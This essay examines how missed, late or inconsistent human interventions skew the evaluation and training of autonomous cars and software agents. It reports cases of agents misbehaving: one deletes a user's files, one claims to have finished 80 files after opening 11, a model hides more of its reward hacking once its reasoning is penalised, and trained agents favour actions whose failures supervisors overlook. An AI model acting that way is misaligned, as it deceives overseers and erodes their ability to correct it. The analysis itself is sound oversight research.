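When a safety driver takes over, nobody sees what the car would have done next. Waymo estimates this with a simulation. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, describe the procedure:

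1. The simulation starts from the car's position and speed just before the takeover. It runs the software that was driving at the time on the recorded sensor data, to estimate how the car would have continued.
2. It compares the car's simulated path with the recorded paths of other road users. If they never overlap, there is no predicted contact.
3. If they do overlap, a model estimates how the other people would have braked or swerved in response to the car.
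4. If contact still occurs, analysts estimate how severe it would have been.

The third step matters because other people reacted to what the safety driver did. Suppose the car slows for a pedestrian standing near a crosswalk, and the safety driver speeds up again after seeing that the pedestrian doesn't want to cross. The driver behind has no reason to slow down. If the simulated car keeps braking while the recorded car behind it drives on, the two cars overlap in the simulation, even though a real driver would probably have braked.

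Schwall and colleagues applied the method to Waymo's cars in the Phoenix area, which drove 6.1 million miles with safety drivers in 2019 and 65,000 miles without a driver in 2019 and 2020. The cars had 20 actual contacts with other road users, and the simulations predicted another 27 if the safety drivers had not taken over. Eight of these 47 events were, or would have been, severe enough to set off an airbag in one of the vehicles. Counting only the actual contacts would have missed more than half of the total.

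The simulations predicted no contact for more than 99.9% of takeovers. If that share covers the same miles, there must have been more than 27,000 takeovers, or at least one every 226 miles. That is about 50 times the rate Waymo reported in California for 2018, which was one per 11,017 miles. The places and years differ, but much of the gap probably comes from how takeovers are defined. Schwall and colleagues count every switch out of automated driving and note that only a tiny fraction relate to safety.

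A takeover that stops a car from running a red light is necessary even if the crossing is empty, so it would be wrong to conclude that 99.9% of takeovers were unnecessary. When Google replayed the 69 safety-related takeovers in its first California report, it found that 13 would have ended in contact. The car would have been at fault in 10 of those, including two with traffic cones, according to 9to5Google. Dixit and colleagues report that Google also considered the other 56 critical to safety, for reasons such as the car failing to perceive traffic lights or to yield to pedestrians.

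The predictions also depend on Waymo's own model of how people react, which gives a single response, though real drivers' responses would vary. Schwall and colleagues call the simulations "informative, but not definitive".

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) explains that this method simulates only the moments when the safety driver took control, so it does not test the driving that nobody corrected. This limitation has only a small effect on the collision count, because if a driver misses a failure and the car hits something, that collision is already counted.

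The gap is much larger for judging whether the behavior was acceptable. Running a red light at an empty crossing causes neither a takeover nor a contact, so the method does not cover it. For the delivery vehicle, replay would help the operator identify which interventions were false alarms, but m would remain unknown.

Waymo does not rely on replay alone. But for an engineer who trains on the log, replay mostly improves the labels on parts that were already labeled.

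### Changes over months of driving

Simulator studies show that attention can fade within an hour, but a driver who uses the same system for months may also come to rely on it more. California's early reports contain weak evidence of this. Dixit and colleagues found that test drivers took about 0.83 seconds on average to respond to the cars' fault alerts, and that response times rose as each company accumulated miles. The correlations were statistically significant but small, at 0.12 for Mercedes-Benz and 0.16 for Google, so accumulated miles explain only about 1.5% and 2.6% of the variation in response times.

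Dixit and colleagues interpret the trend as a sign of growing trust. The data don't show whether individual drivers slowed down, since the mileage is a total for each company, and its drivers or routes may have changed. The times are also measured from the alert, so they exclude failures that the car didn't detect.

Ordinary drivers have less training than test drivers, and usually nobody checks whether they are watching. The NTSB found that the driver's inattention and overreliance on the automation were part of the probable cause of two crashes of partly automated cars, in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and in Culver City, California, in 2018. Like the Tempe case, these investigations don't show how common such lapses are.

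*The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) cites research by Pipkorn and colleagues in which drivers paid less attention to the road when they used assistance systems. That fits the simulator results, but the systems may not fully explain the difference. People tend to switch them on when driving is easy, and they might look away more on an empty highway even without them. Recordings of the same drivers on the same roads, before and after they got used to the system, give better evidence about the effect of automation.

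### Driverless cars and remote staff

If nobody sits in the car, any human help has to come remotely. California's final disengagement report covers 4.19 million driverless test miles, nearly half of the total. Commercial services drive even more miles and never had to file those reports. Waymo alone drove 61.5 million miles in the state between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California State Assembly.

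The state's rules distinguish remote drivers, who steer and brake, from remote assistants, who give a car information or advice. If an assistant joins only when the car requests help, nobody supervises the rest of the trip. A stretch without help then shows only that the car sent no request, and it also sends none when it fails to detect a problem.

Driverless cars sometimes stop in traffic and can't continue. Outsiders struggle to count these failures, even though they are conspicuous and can last for minutes or hours. In January 2023, San Francisco's transportation authority described a series of emergency calls about stopped or erratic cars. It thought the calls probably covered only a fraction of the stops, because most happened late at night and many witnesses wouldn't think to call. The DMV learned of such stops only from social media and the news. Since April 2026, companies have had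 to report them, including how long the car was stopped and whether several of the company's cars stopped at once.

Several cars can fail at once. When a power cut in December 2025 put out traffic signals in San Francisco, Waymo cars stopped on the roads. They eventually completed their trips, but an event like this could overwhelm remote staff who cope easily on a normal day. A miss rate measured when only one car at a time needs attention would then understate how often staff miss problems during such an event.

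A company usually knows more about such events than anyone else, because it holds the video and the vehicle data. Lin and colleagues warn that it may also have an interest in how an evaluation turns out. In October 2023, another car threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged the person 20 feet. The DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused its video of the incident before the dragging.

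A remote supervisor who watches several vehicles can also miss problems on the ones they aren't looking at. Suppose the supervisor of the delivery vehicle now has four vehicles and looks at each for ten seconds in turn, so each goes unwatched for 30 seconds out of every 40. If the supervisor still misses 30% of brief problems on the screen they are watching, and all of those on the other screens, m rises from 30% to about 83%. A non-intervention then multiplies the odds of acceptable behavior by only 1.2.

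The same supervisor could still catch nearly every long stop, because a vehicle that blocks a junction for a minute will appear on the screen at least once before it moves.

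## Do people who supervise software agents also miss problems?

A software agent can edit files, run code or make purchases, and its supervisor usually monitors it by reading text. The supervisor can refuse when the agent asks permission for an action, interrupt the agent while it works, and reject or undo the result afterwards. Approving a request, letting a run continue and accepting a change are therefore all non-interventions, even though approving a request takes a click.

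With an approval prompt, the person doesn't have to react quickly, because the agent waits for an answer, like the robot in the off-switch game. But the prompt helps only if the person reads it and understands what the agent is about to do.

### Permission prompts

In its manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asks for approval before it runs commands or changes files. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and warns of "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the acceptance rate at 97%.

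A high approval rate doesn't prove that users miss problems. If 3% of commands are bad and a user rejects exactly those, the user approves 97% and misses none of the bad ones. A user who rejects 3% of commands at random, without reading them, also approves 97% but on average misses 97% of the bad ones. Telling these users apart requires knowing which commands were bad.

Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though approving it did no damage. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, so the miss rate m was about 86%. Even if testers approved every harmless command, an approval multiplied the odds that a command was safe by less than 1.2.

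Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This resembles the vigilance decrement, the decline in detection during long monitoring tasks. But if testers who clicked through prompts quickly were more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt, part of the drop may reflect which testers saw the late commands rather than declining attention.

The testers weren't risking their own code, and developers may read more carefully when a command could delete their work. Anthropic also published the result while promoting an automated replacement for the prompts. But even if developers caught half of the dangerous commands in their own projects, their approval would only roughly double the odds that a command was safe.

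The automated replacement, a classifier, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers would have added little as a second check, since they rejected only 6 of the 116 commands the classifier let through (5%), compared with 15% of those it blocked. The commands that got past the classifier seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

Users are able to say no, since they reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. A plan is easier to judge than a line of code, and users aren't asked to review one dozens of times an hour. It also gives them more to disagree with, so many of these rejections may reflect a preference for another approach rather than an error in the plan.

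### From approving to interrupting

Many users stop answering permission prompts altogether. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the prompts bypassed. In August 2026, the company made the classifier the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In those sessions, the user gets a question only when the agent asks one or when the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in total. An engineer who trains on logs from either kind of session and assumes the user approved every executed command would credit the user with decisions that the classifier made, or that nobody made.

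People seem to rely more on automatic approval as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% by 750 sessions.

People with about ten sessions behind them interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops, typically after about 45 seconds.) Anthropic concludes that users change how they supervise as they gain experience. Beginners check each step in advance and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Without the interruption figures, letting the agent run would look like the complacency that experiments have found in people who supervise reliable machines.

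This reading is plausible. If people catch only 5% of dangerous commands after 50 prompts, they lose little by giving up the prompts, and they may use the time saved to watch for trouble when it matters.

The interruption rate can't confirm this, though, because it doesn't show what users missed. Suppose a beginner's agent goes wrong in 10% of turns and the beginner interrupts half of those. An experienced user sets harder tasks, so the agent goes wrong in 30% of turns, and the user interrupts 30% of those. The interruption rate rises from 5% to 9%, as in Anthropic's data, but the share of problems missed rises from 50% to 70%. Anthropic acknowledges that harder tasks may explain part of the increase in interruptions. It also notes that the default settings steer new users toward approving each step.

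Many interruptions aren't responses to bad behavior either. Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to sort 500,000 of them by reason. In 32% of cases the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In others, users already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. The study did not check the uninterrupted turns of new and experienced users for errors, which would be necessary to decide between the two readings.

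Without prompts, an agent can also work for a long time before anyone intervenes. Nolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, reports that the investor Matt Shumer was running an agent with fewer restrictions than normal when it deleted almost all the files on his computer. The agent had worked alone for more than an hour before he stopped it.

### What an unreverted change proves

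Programmers usually also review an agent's work before it becomes part of a shared program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief asked them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. Output was measured in merged pull requests, which are proposed changes that the team has accepted into the shared code.

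Output per developer had about doubled by April 2026. The total number of proposed changes had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025, but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Review became thinner:

| Share of proposed changes with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
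| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read every line and found nothing wrong, or may have read nothing. Reviewers had too much to read, which seems to explain the thinner review better than trust in AI-written code does. Changes labeled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments than similar changes and took about 20% longer from first review to merging. Late in the study, the company also began to approve some changes automatically.

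The share of changes that developers reverted, or undid after the team had accepted them, fell slightly. If the missing review had mattered, we might expect more reverts.

But a revert is itself an intervention, and people miss problems at that stage too. Somebody has to notice a problem, trace it to a particular change and decide that undoing the change is better than writing a fix. An undiscovered security hole doesn't lead to a revert, and neither does clumsy code that will slow down next year's work.

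The share of changes that a company reverts can stay steady while the number of faults it misses grows. Suppose a company accepts 1,000 changes in one month, of which 50 are faulty, and reverts 20 of the faulty ones. In a later month it accepts 2,000, of which 160 are faulty, and reverts 40 of the faulty ones. The company reverts 2% of its changes in both months, but the number of faulty changes left in the program rises from 30 to 120.

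The lack of a revert is still some evidence of a change's quality. If a change breaks the payment page, customers will complain whether or not anybody reviewed the code, so a surge of such failures would probably have shown up at this company. He and colleagues also found that developers who merged an AI-written change were no more likely to propose a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the code base over the next two weeks. They take the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not against slower or less visible problems.

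If an engineer trains a coding agent on accepted changes, "merged and never reverted" is therefore a reasonable label for code that doesn't visibly break things, but a poor one for code that is secure or easy to maintain.

### Results that look right

Reviewers can also pass bad work because the result is correct. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes fieldwork for the research institute Data & Society in a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on routine research tasks. One task used video of fruit flies and a small light. The agent had to calculate each fly's average speed with the light on and off, then average the results across the group.

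The agent's numbers fell within the allowed tolerance, and the scientists at first believed it had succeeded. When they checked its method, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that fly happened to move at close to the average speed. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The same shortcut could give a badly wrong answer on another set of flies, and an agent trained on the accepted result would learn to use the shortcut.

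Some errors are hard to see even for an expert who knows what to look for. In another task, the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The lead researcher checked a plot of the left and right legs, which should alternate when a fly walks. This check quickly exposes many errors. But Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that passes data between the two programming languages can shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs without errors, and the plot still looks plausible.

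Reading everything an agent did is rarely practical. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents had to answer one trivia question about which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which a supervisor reading 240 words a minute would need about half an hour to read.

OpenAI told users of ChatGPT's agent mode that "you're always in control" because they can interrupt it or stop a task at any point. Passi and Singh object that a pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell when to press it. Their cases come from one laboratory whose staff were looking for failures, so the cases can't show how often ordinary users accept flawed work.

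A supervisor who has no time to read the log may rely on the agent's own summary, which can be false. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Fortune about a user who gave Claude Code 80 files to check and, where possible, repair. The agent said it had finished all 80 and provided a full report. According to Nolan's article, the user looked more closely and found that the agent had opened only 11.

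This is a second-hand account of a single case, but it shows how an agent's report can make a review worthless. The agent would have reported 80 finished files whether it had opened 80 or 11, so a user who read only its summary would have accepted the work either way. A record of which files were opened doesn't depend on the agent's honesty. If the user had checked two of the 80 files at random against that record, they would have had a 98% chance of finding at least one that the agent hadn't opened.

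### Loosening supervision as the record grows

Coding-agent users mostly decide for themselves when to stop checking, but a pilot in Utah sets in advance when physicians reduce their checks. Since October 2026, an AI system from the company Nolla Health has been able to issue new acne prescriptions from a short list of skin treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

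The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for 12 months, makes the company responsible for monitoring risks, and states that it is not an endorsement of the system.

A count of patients justifies less supervision only if the physicians would have caught bad prescriptions. If they reject none, the rule of three gives these upper limits on the share of prescriptions that are bad:

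| Physicians' miss rate | After 100 patients | After 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 4.3% | 0.9% |
| 86%, as for Anthropic's testers | 22% | 4.4% |

Physicians who know they are responsible for a patient should do much better than the testers, but the operator would need to measure this, for example by having a second physician recheck some approvals.

Replacing approval in advance with review afterwards also makes sense only if a late correction still helps. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends closer monitoring where the stakes are high and actions are hard to reverse. An acne pilot is a sensible place to try review afterwards, because a patient can usually stop using a cream that irritates the skin. Relying on later review would be harder to defend for a drug that can do lasting harm within days.

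Before the physicians switch to a weekly sample, the first 500 patients should include the kinds of cases that are likely to go wrong. If one patient in 200 has a condition that rules out a particular cream, there is a 61% chance that the first 100 patients include no such patient, and an 8% chance that the first 500 include none. The count should also start again if the company replaces the underlying model, because the earlier record is of a different system.

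An earlier Utah pilot lets an AI system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for 192 drugs. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes real-time review for the first 250 patients, while Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes it for the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs. The difference matters because, if each patient renewed one drug, 250 patients would provide little more than one case per drug on average, which is almost no evidence about any particular drug.

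A weekly sample can track the overall error rate if the physicians choose it at random, but it catches few individual errors. Suppose the acne system issues 200 prescriptions a week and two of them are bad. A physician checks 20 of the 200 and misses 30% of the bad ones in that sample. The physician would then catch about one bad prescription every seven weeks, and about 13 others would go through in that time.

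## What do missed problems do to the values an agent learns?

When a supervisor misses problems, the agent learns to underestimate how bad risky actions are. Suppose the delivery vehicle loses 1 point for each intervention and nothing else is penalized, as in Luo and colleagues' reward scheme. Suppose also that some action, such as cutting across a parking lot, turns out to be unacceptable with probability p. If the supervisor intervened exactly when the action was unacceptable, the vehicle would lose p points on average each time it took the action, and with enough driving its learned penalty would settle near p.

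An imperfect supervisor intervenes in the unacceptable cases they catch, which make up p(1 − m) of the total, and in some acceptable ones, which make up (1 − p)f. Instead of p, the vehicle therefore learns a penalty of

p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f.

More driving makes this estimate more precise but doesn't bring it closer to p, because the supervisor keeps missing the same share of problems.

The same formula can be written as f + p(1 − m − f). The amount f applies to every action, however safe, and the part that depends on risk is scaled down by a factor of 1 − m − f.

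| Chance that the action is unacceptable | True penalty | Learned penalty, m = 30%, f = 0 | Learned penalty, m = 30%, f = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0.020 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.035 | 0.054 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.070 | 0.088 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.140 | 0.156 |

If m and f are the same for every action and add up to less than 1, riskier actions still have higher penalties. A vehicle optimized only to avoid interventions would then make the same choices as it would under a perfect supervisor.

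But a delivery vehicle also has to deliver groceries on time. Suppose that cutting across the parking lot saves time worth 0.08 points and is unacceptable in 10% of cases. The true average penalty is 0.10 points, so the shortcut loses 0.02 points on average. With m at 30% and f at 0, the vehicle learns a penalty of only 0.07, so the shortcut seems to gain 0.01 points and the vehicle takes it. The same happens with any shortcut whose benefit lies between p(1 − m) and p. If the supervisor misses 80% of problems, a shortcut with a 10% risk looks worthwhile if it saves time worth more than 0.02 points.

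Unnecessary interventions don't cancel this out. With f at 2%, the shortcut's learned penalty rises to 0.088, which is closer to the true 0.10. But the penalty for a safe route also rises, from 0 to 0.02. The gap between them is then only 0.068, so the shortcut looks slightly better relative to the safe route than it did before.

Pronovost and colleagues reach the same result for missed interventions with their emergency stop. If a supervisor misses a share p of the moments that call for a stop, the average penalty at those moments shrinks from −1 to −(1 − p). They tested this on a simulated spacecraft landing task, using both Luo and colleagues' method, which trains the agent only to avoid interventions, and their own, which also keeps the agent close to its earlier behavior.

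| Share of steps calling for a stop that the supervisor missed | Landings that succeeded, avoiding interventions only | Landings that succeeded, also staying close to earlier behavior |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66% | 99% |
| 40% | 58% | 99% |
| 80% | 31% | 99% |
| 95% | 53% | 97% |
| 99% | 20% | 95% |

The results for Luo and colleagues' method are imprecise, with margins of plus or minus about 20 percentage points, so the rise at 95% probably means little. The other method's results hardly worsened. However, the simulated supervisor missed each step independently, as in Luo and colleagues' simulations, which makes misses do unusually little harm. Even a supervisor who misses 99% of steps this way has a 63% chance of stopping a craft that falls too fast for 100 steps in a row.

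### When the more dangerous action looks safer

Supervisors find some problems much harder to see than others, so m usually differs between actions. This can reverse their order.

Suppose the vehicle has two ways to get past a parked van. It can swing out into the oncoming lane, which is unacceptable in 10% of cases because another car is coming. The supervisor sees oncoming cars clearly and misses only 10% of these cases. Or it can stay in its lane and squeeze past the van, which is unacceptable in 20% of cases because it passes too close to the doors. The camera shows this gap badly, so the supervisor misses 70% of those cases. If we ignore unnecessary interventions, the learned penalties are

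- 0.10 × 0.9 = 0.09 for swinging out
- 0.20 × 0.3 = 0.06 for squeezing past.

Squeezing past a van is twice as risky as swinging out, but the supervisor is only a third as likely to catch a problem, so squeezing past is penalized less. A vehicle that picks the action with the lower penalty will squeeze past every van. For every 100 vans, unacceptable passes then rise from 10 to 20, while interventions fall from 9 to 6, which the operator would see in the log as a one-third improvement.

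An agent that chooses the action with the best learned value will run into missed problems more often than the supervisor's average miss rate suggests. Suppose a vehicle can pass a van in 20 slightly different ways, each unacceptable in 10% of cases. The supervisor misses 10% of the problems with 19 of them and 70% of the problems with the last. While the vehicle tries all 20 equally often, the overall miss rate is 13% and the supervisor intervenes on 8.7% of passes. The vehicle learns a penalty of 0.09 for each of the 19 and 0.03 for the last, so after training it uses only the last. The miss rate is then 70%, and interventions fall by about two-thirds, to 3% of passes, even though 10% of passes are still unacceptable.

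This can happen even if the vehicle has no information about a supervisor. Training compares many actions and keeps those with the lowest recorded penalty, which can be low either because the action is safe or because people overlook its failures. The more actions the vehicle tries, the more likely it is that one of them has failures that are hard to see.

A method that copies recorded driving is less exposed to this problem. If squeezing past makes up 5% of the passes in the training data, it will also make up about 5% of the agent's passes. An agent that always takes the action with the lowest learned penalty can squeeze past routinely, even if such misses were rare in the data.

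The same logic applies when an automated monitor replaces the supervisor. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) argues that an agent can learn to treat safety rules as obstacles if it earns rewards for completing a mission and loses them only when an imperfect monitor detects a violation. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) finds in a payoff model that, on tasks an agent can't solve honestly, a penalty for detected cheating favors concealed over open cheating whenever concealment lowers the agent's payoff by less than the penalty it avoids.

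Google has reported something similar in a language model, according to figures from its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The figures concern reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut that earns a good grade without doing the task properly. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, training put pressure on the reasoning the model wrote before answering. Over the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

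If the signs of hacking fairly reflect the number of shortcuts, the number that the model did not mention roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run without this pressure, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the pressure caused the change. This is only loosely similar to human supervision, because no person was watching and deciding when to step in. But in both cases the penalty depends on whether a fault is visible, so training can reduce the penalty by making the fault less visible.

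### When the intervention comes late

A problem that the supervisor catches late can also produce wrong values. Suppose the system logs five steps a second, and the vehicle starts to drift toward the curb eight seconds, or 40 steps, before the supervisor takes over. Expert Intervention Learning, with the settings that Spencer and colleagues used for their model car, would label the last 15 steps as bad and the 25 before them as good enough. The vehicle would learn to avoid being close to the curb, but it would also learn that starting to drift toward it is fine.

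In reinforcement learning, the value of a step depends on the value of whatever follows it. Spencer and colleagues point out that their scores don't have this property. Each score only has to fit the label on its own step and the comparisons with the expert's actions, so a "bad" label near the curb doesn't correct a "good" label five seconds earlier.

Reinforcement learning methods such as Luo and colleagues' pass values backward through time, which corrects part of the error that missed problems cause. If each step back reduces a penalty by 1%, a 1-point penalty for an intervention adds a penalty of about 0.67 points 40 steps earlier. The start of the drift therefore receives part of the penalty without anyone having to decide when the mistake began.

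Harmless steps before the drift are also penalized, but averaging over enough drives mostly distinguishes them from the drift that caused the intervention. If the vehicle turns into the same street on 50 drives and one ends in an intervention, turning into the street gets an average penalty of at most 0.02. If four out of five drifts end in an intervention, drifting gets an average penalty of up to 0.8.

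Passing values backward doesn't help with a drift that draws no intervention, because there is no penalty to pass back. Long delays also make it hard to work out which action was at fault, because many others come between the mistake and the penalty. Pronovost and colleagues tested the effect of delay by having a simulated supervisor press the stop a fixed number of steps after the reason to stop arose. With Luo and colleagues' method, the spacecraft landed successfully in 62% of attempts with no delay, 35% with a delay of 20 steps and 1% with a delay of 32. The method that also stays close to earlier behavior succeeded at least 99% of the time at every delay up to 64 steps. In this test, passing values backward was not enough by itself to handle late interventions.

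How the algorithm treats a supervisor's emergency stop also affects the values the agent learns. Pronovost and colleagues found that when the algorithm treated a stop as the end of the attempt, with no value afterward, the agent learned to avoid stops above all else. This happened even when they set the penalty for a stop to zero, because a stop cut off every later reward. The agent gave up its useful earlier behavior, and its success rate collapsed. The researchers therefore end the recording at the stop but still count the estimated value of the situation the agent had reached.

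### Learning from delayed interventions on a simulated highway

Zhu and colleagues directly studied late interventions by human supervisors. People supervised a simulated car in three tasks: traveling as far as possible along a busy four-lane highway, getting through a roundabout, and turning left across traffic at an intersection. The car needed only acceleration and steering commands, so people could easily take over.

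The supervisors stepped in promptly at first. After a fixed number of interventions, the researchers raised the amount of error the supervisors were supposed to tolerate before taking over. This was meant to imitate a person who becomes less attentive as they come to trust an improving agent. Some delays also happened without prompting, and several times the supervisor didn't react in time.

After each intervention, the supervisor rated how late it had come:

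1. The car had made a minor mistake, such as slowing down slightly.
2. The car had made a significant mistake, such as one that would lead to a crash within ten steps.
3. The attempt was about to fail unless the supervisor acted immediately.
4. The car had already crashed, or the supervisor took over too late to save it.

Their method, Learning from Delayed Intervention, uses these ratings to compare short segments of driving. It assumes that a supervisor takes over once the errors in a segment add up to more than they currently tolerate. If a supervisor at level 3 took over at the end of one segment, and a supervisor at level 2 let another segment pass, the interrupted segment must have been worse, because its errors exceeded the higher limit while the other segment's errors stayed below the lower one.

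The method does not compare a segment interrupted at level 1 with one left uninterrupted at level 4, because the uninterrupted segment may well be the worse of the two. An alert supervisor at level 1 might interrupt a slight slowdown, while a distracted one at level 4 lets a dangerous swerve pass. A non-intervention is therefore weaker evidence of acceptable behavior when the supervisor was tolerating more.

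The algorithm learns a cost for every step and adds these up to get the cost of a segment. If two segments have total costs C₁ and C₂, it puts the probability that the first is worse at

exp(C₁) / (exp(C₁) + exp(C₂)).

With total costs of 2 and 1, for example, the probability is about 73%. Training adjusts the costs of individual steps until these probabilities fit the comparisons, so nobody has to decide in advance how many steps before a takeover were bad. If drifting appears mostly in interrupted segments and ordinary steering appears in both kinds, training assigns most of the cost to drifting.

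The driving policy then learns to copy the supervisor's actions during takeovers and to keep the learned cost low the rest of the time. The table compares this method with two earlier ones. An attempt ended early if the car left the road, drove on the wrong side or hit another vehicle.

| | Expert Intervention Learning | HG-DAgger | Learning from Delayed Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway: distance traveled (simulator units) | 130 | 510 | 928 |
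| Highway: attempts that ended early | 100% | 85% | 34% |
| Roundabout: attempts completed | 61% | 61% | 72% |
| Roundabout: attempts that ended early | 30% | 36% | 24% |
| Intersection: attempts completed | 48% | 52% | 51% |
| Intersection: attempts that ended early | 44% | 45% | 40% |

On the highway, Expert Intervention Learning drove faster than the two other methods in the table and crashed or left the road every time. Zhu and colleagues explain that the method favors behavior that drew no intervention, which would work if interventions came promptly. When they came late, it learned an "overly optimistic cost function". HG-DAgger uses the same takeovers but discards the stretches without intervention, and it drove about four times as far.

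The choice of window does not explain the failure. Zhu and colleagues tried windows of 5 and 30 steps before each takeover. The car drove poorly both when they labeled every step outside the window as good and when they labeled all 30 steps inside the longer window as bad. The longer window evidently contained both good and bad driving. The version they report labeled only steps more than 30 steps before a takeover as good, and it still failed on the highway.

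The pattern was weaker in the other two tasks. Expert Intervention Learning had slightly fewer early endings than HG-DAgger in both, so false approvals did not always outweigh the benefit of learning from driving in which the human did not intervene. At the intersection, the differences between all the methods were small. Other cars in that simulator often crash into each other and block the road, which limits how well any method can do.

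Optimistic labels may not be the only reason Expert Intervention Learning did so badly on the highway. Besides learning from the timing of interventions, the new method needed a constraint that adds random errors to the supervisor's actions and trains the cost of each altered action to match the size of the error. When Zhu and colleagues removed this constraint, 99% of highway attempts ended early and the car drove even faster than with Expert Intervention Learning. A method that used the constraint without learning from the timing of interventions did little better than HG-DAgger, with 84% of attempts ending early.

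The quality of the supervisors' ratings mattered too. When the researchers replaced the ratings with the targets they had originally set, early endings rose from 34% to 58%. That is still well below HG-DAgger's 85%, so even a rough record of how late each intervention came was useful.

### How much delay matters by itself

Zhu and colleagues also varied the length of the delay while keeping the amount of data the same. They used a simulated humanoid body that had to stay upright. It is too difficult for people to control, so another program acted as the expert and measured errors by how far the agent's actions were from the program's own. All three agents learned with HG-DAgger.

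| Average delay in the training data | Reward | Measure of early endings |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4,165 | 2.1 |
| Average | 3,714 | 4.3 |
| High | 3,343 | 6.7 |

HG-DAgger doesn't treat steps without human intervention as approved, so mislabeled approvals can't explain this decline. The rescues themselves had become less useful. A late rescue shows how to recover when the body is about to fall, while an early one shows how to avoid getting that close to falling.

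Learning from untouched steps as if they were good did further harm. In a separate comparison with high delays, Expert Intervention Learning, which learns this way, had a reward of 2,433 and an early-ending measure of 15.1, compared with 3,344 and 6.7 for HG-DAgger. The delay-aware method did best, with 3,863 and 4.0, but its lead was modest. This comparison used only 150 interventions because all the methods came close to the expert with more data.

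All of these experiments took place in simulation, and the researchers largely decided how late the interventions would be. The results therefore show that late interventions can make learned costs too favorable, but not how large the effect would be with a supervisor whose attention wanders naturally. The new method also relies on supervisors to know how late they were. They may not know when a drift began if they noticed it only at the last moment, and they can't rate a drift they never noticed.

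### An inconsistent expert

A supervisor can intervene in a situation one day and let a nearly identical one pass the next. The training data then contain both "acceptable" and "unacceptable" labels for behavior that the agent can't tell apart.

With a reward of −1 per intervention, if the supervisor catches 40% of the times the vehicle cuts a corner, cutting the corner gets 40% of the full penalty on average. In Expert Intervention Learning, labels only push a score to one side or the other of the threshold B. If corner-cutting had its own score, the opposing labels from caught and missed cases would balance exactly at B, whether the supervisor caught 40% of the cases or 4%. A score of B still counts as good enough, so these labels alone give the vehicle no reason to prefer a proper turn. In practice, actions share parts of their scores and takeovers add further constraints, so the result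 is less clear-cut.

Spencer and colleagues tested an inconsistent expert in a racing game where the agent steered using only the image on the screen. The expert was a neural network trained to play the game. It decided when to take over, based on its own scores, and drove during takeovers. It often gave very different scores to scenes that looked alike, so some bad situations were labeled good and some good ones were labeled bad.

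Expert Intervention Learning and HG-DAgger at first learned from fewer examples than DAgger, but then both stopped improving. Spencer and colleagues conclude that inconsistency or poor driving by the expert limits what the agent can learn. The final policy also depended heavily on the initial training settings, because no single policy fitted the contradictory labels best. They suggest that a human novice might have a similar effect.

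False approvals can't fully explain the ceiling, because HG-DAgger hit one too and doesn't train on driving where the expert didn't intervene. An inconsistent expert also takes over at odd moments and may then drive badly. The experiment therefore shows that inconsistent supervision limits learning, but it doesn't separate the harm done by wrongly approved driving from that done by poor interventions.

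A perfectly consistent supervisor can also do damage by tolerating too much. In the simulated version of their model-car experiment, Spencer and colleagues varied how bad an action had to be before the expert took over. An expert who stepped in very readily kept the car from making instructive mistakes and had to supply more examples. An overly passive expert gave the car no corrections or demonstrations, and the car failed to learn. An intermediate tolerance worked best.

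### Avoiding interventions without doing the task

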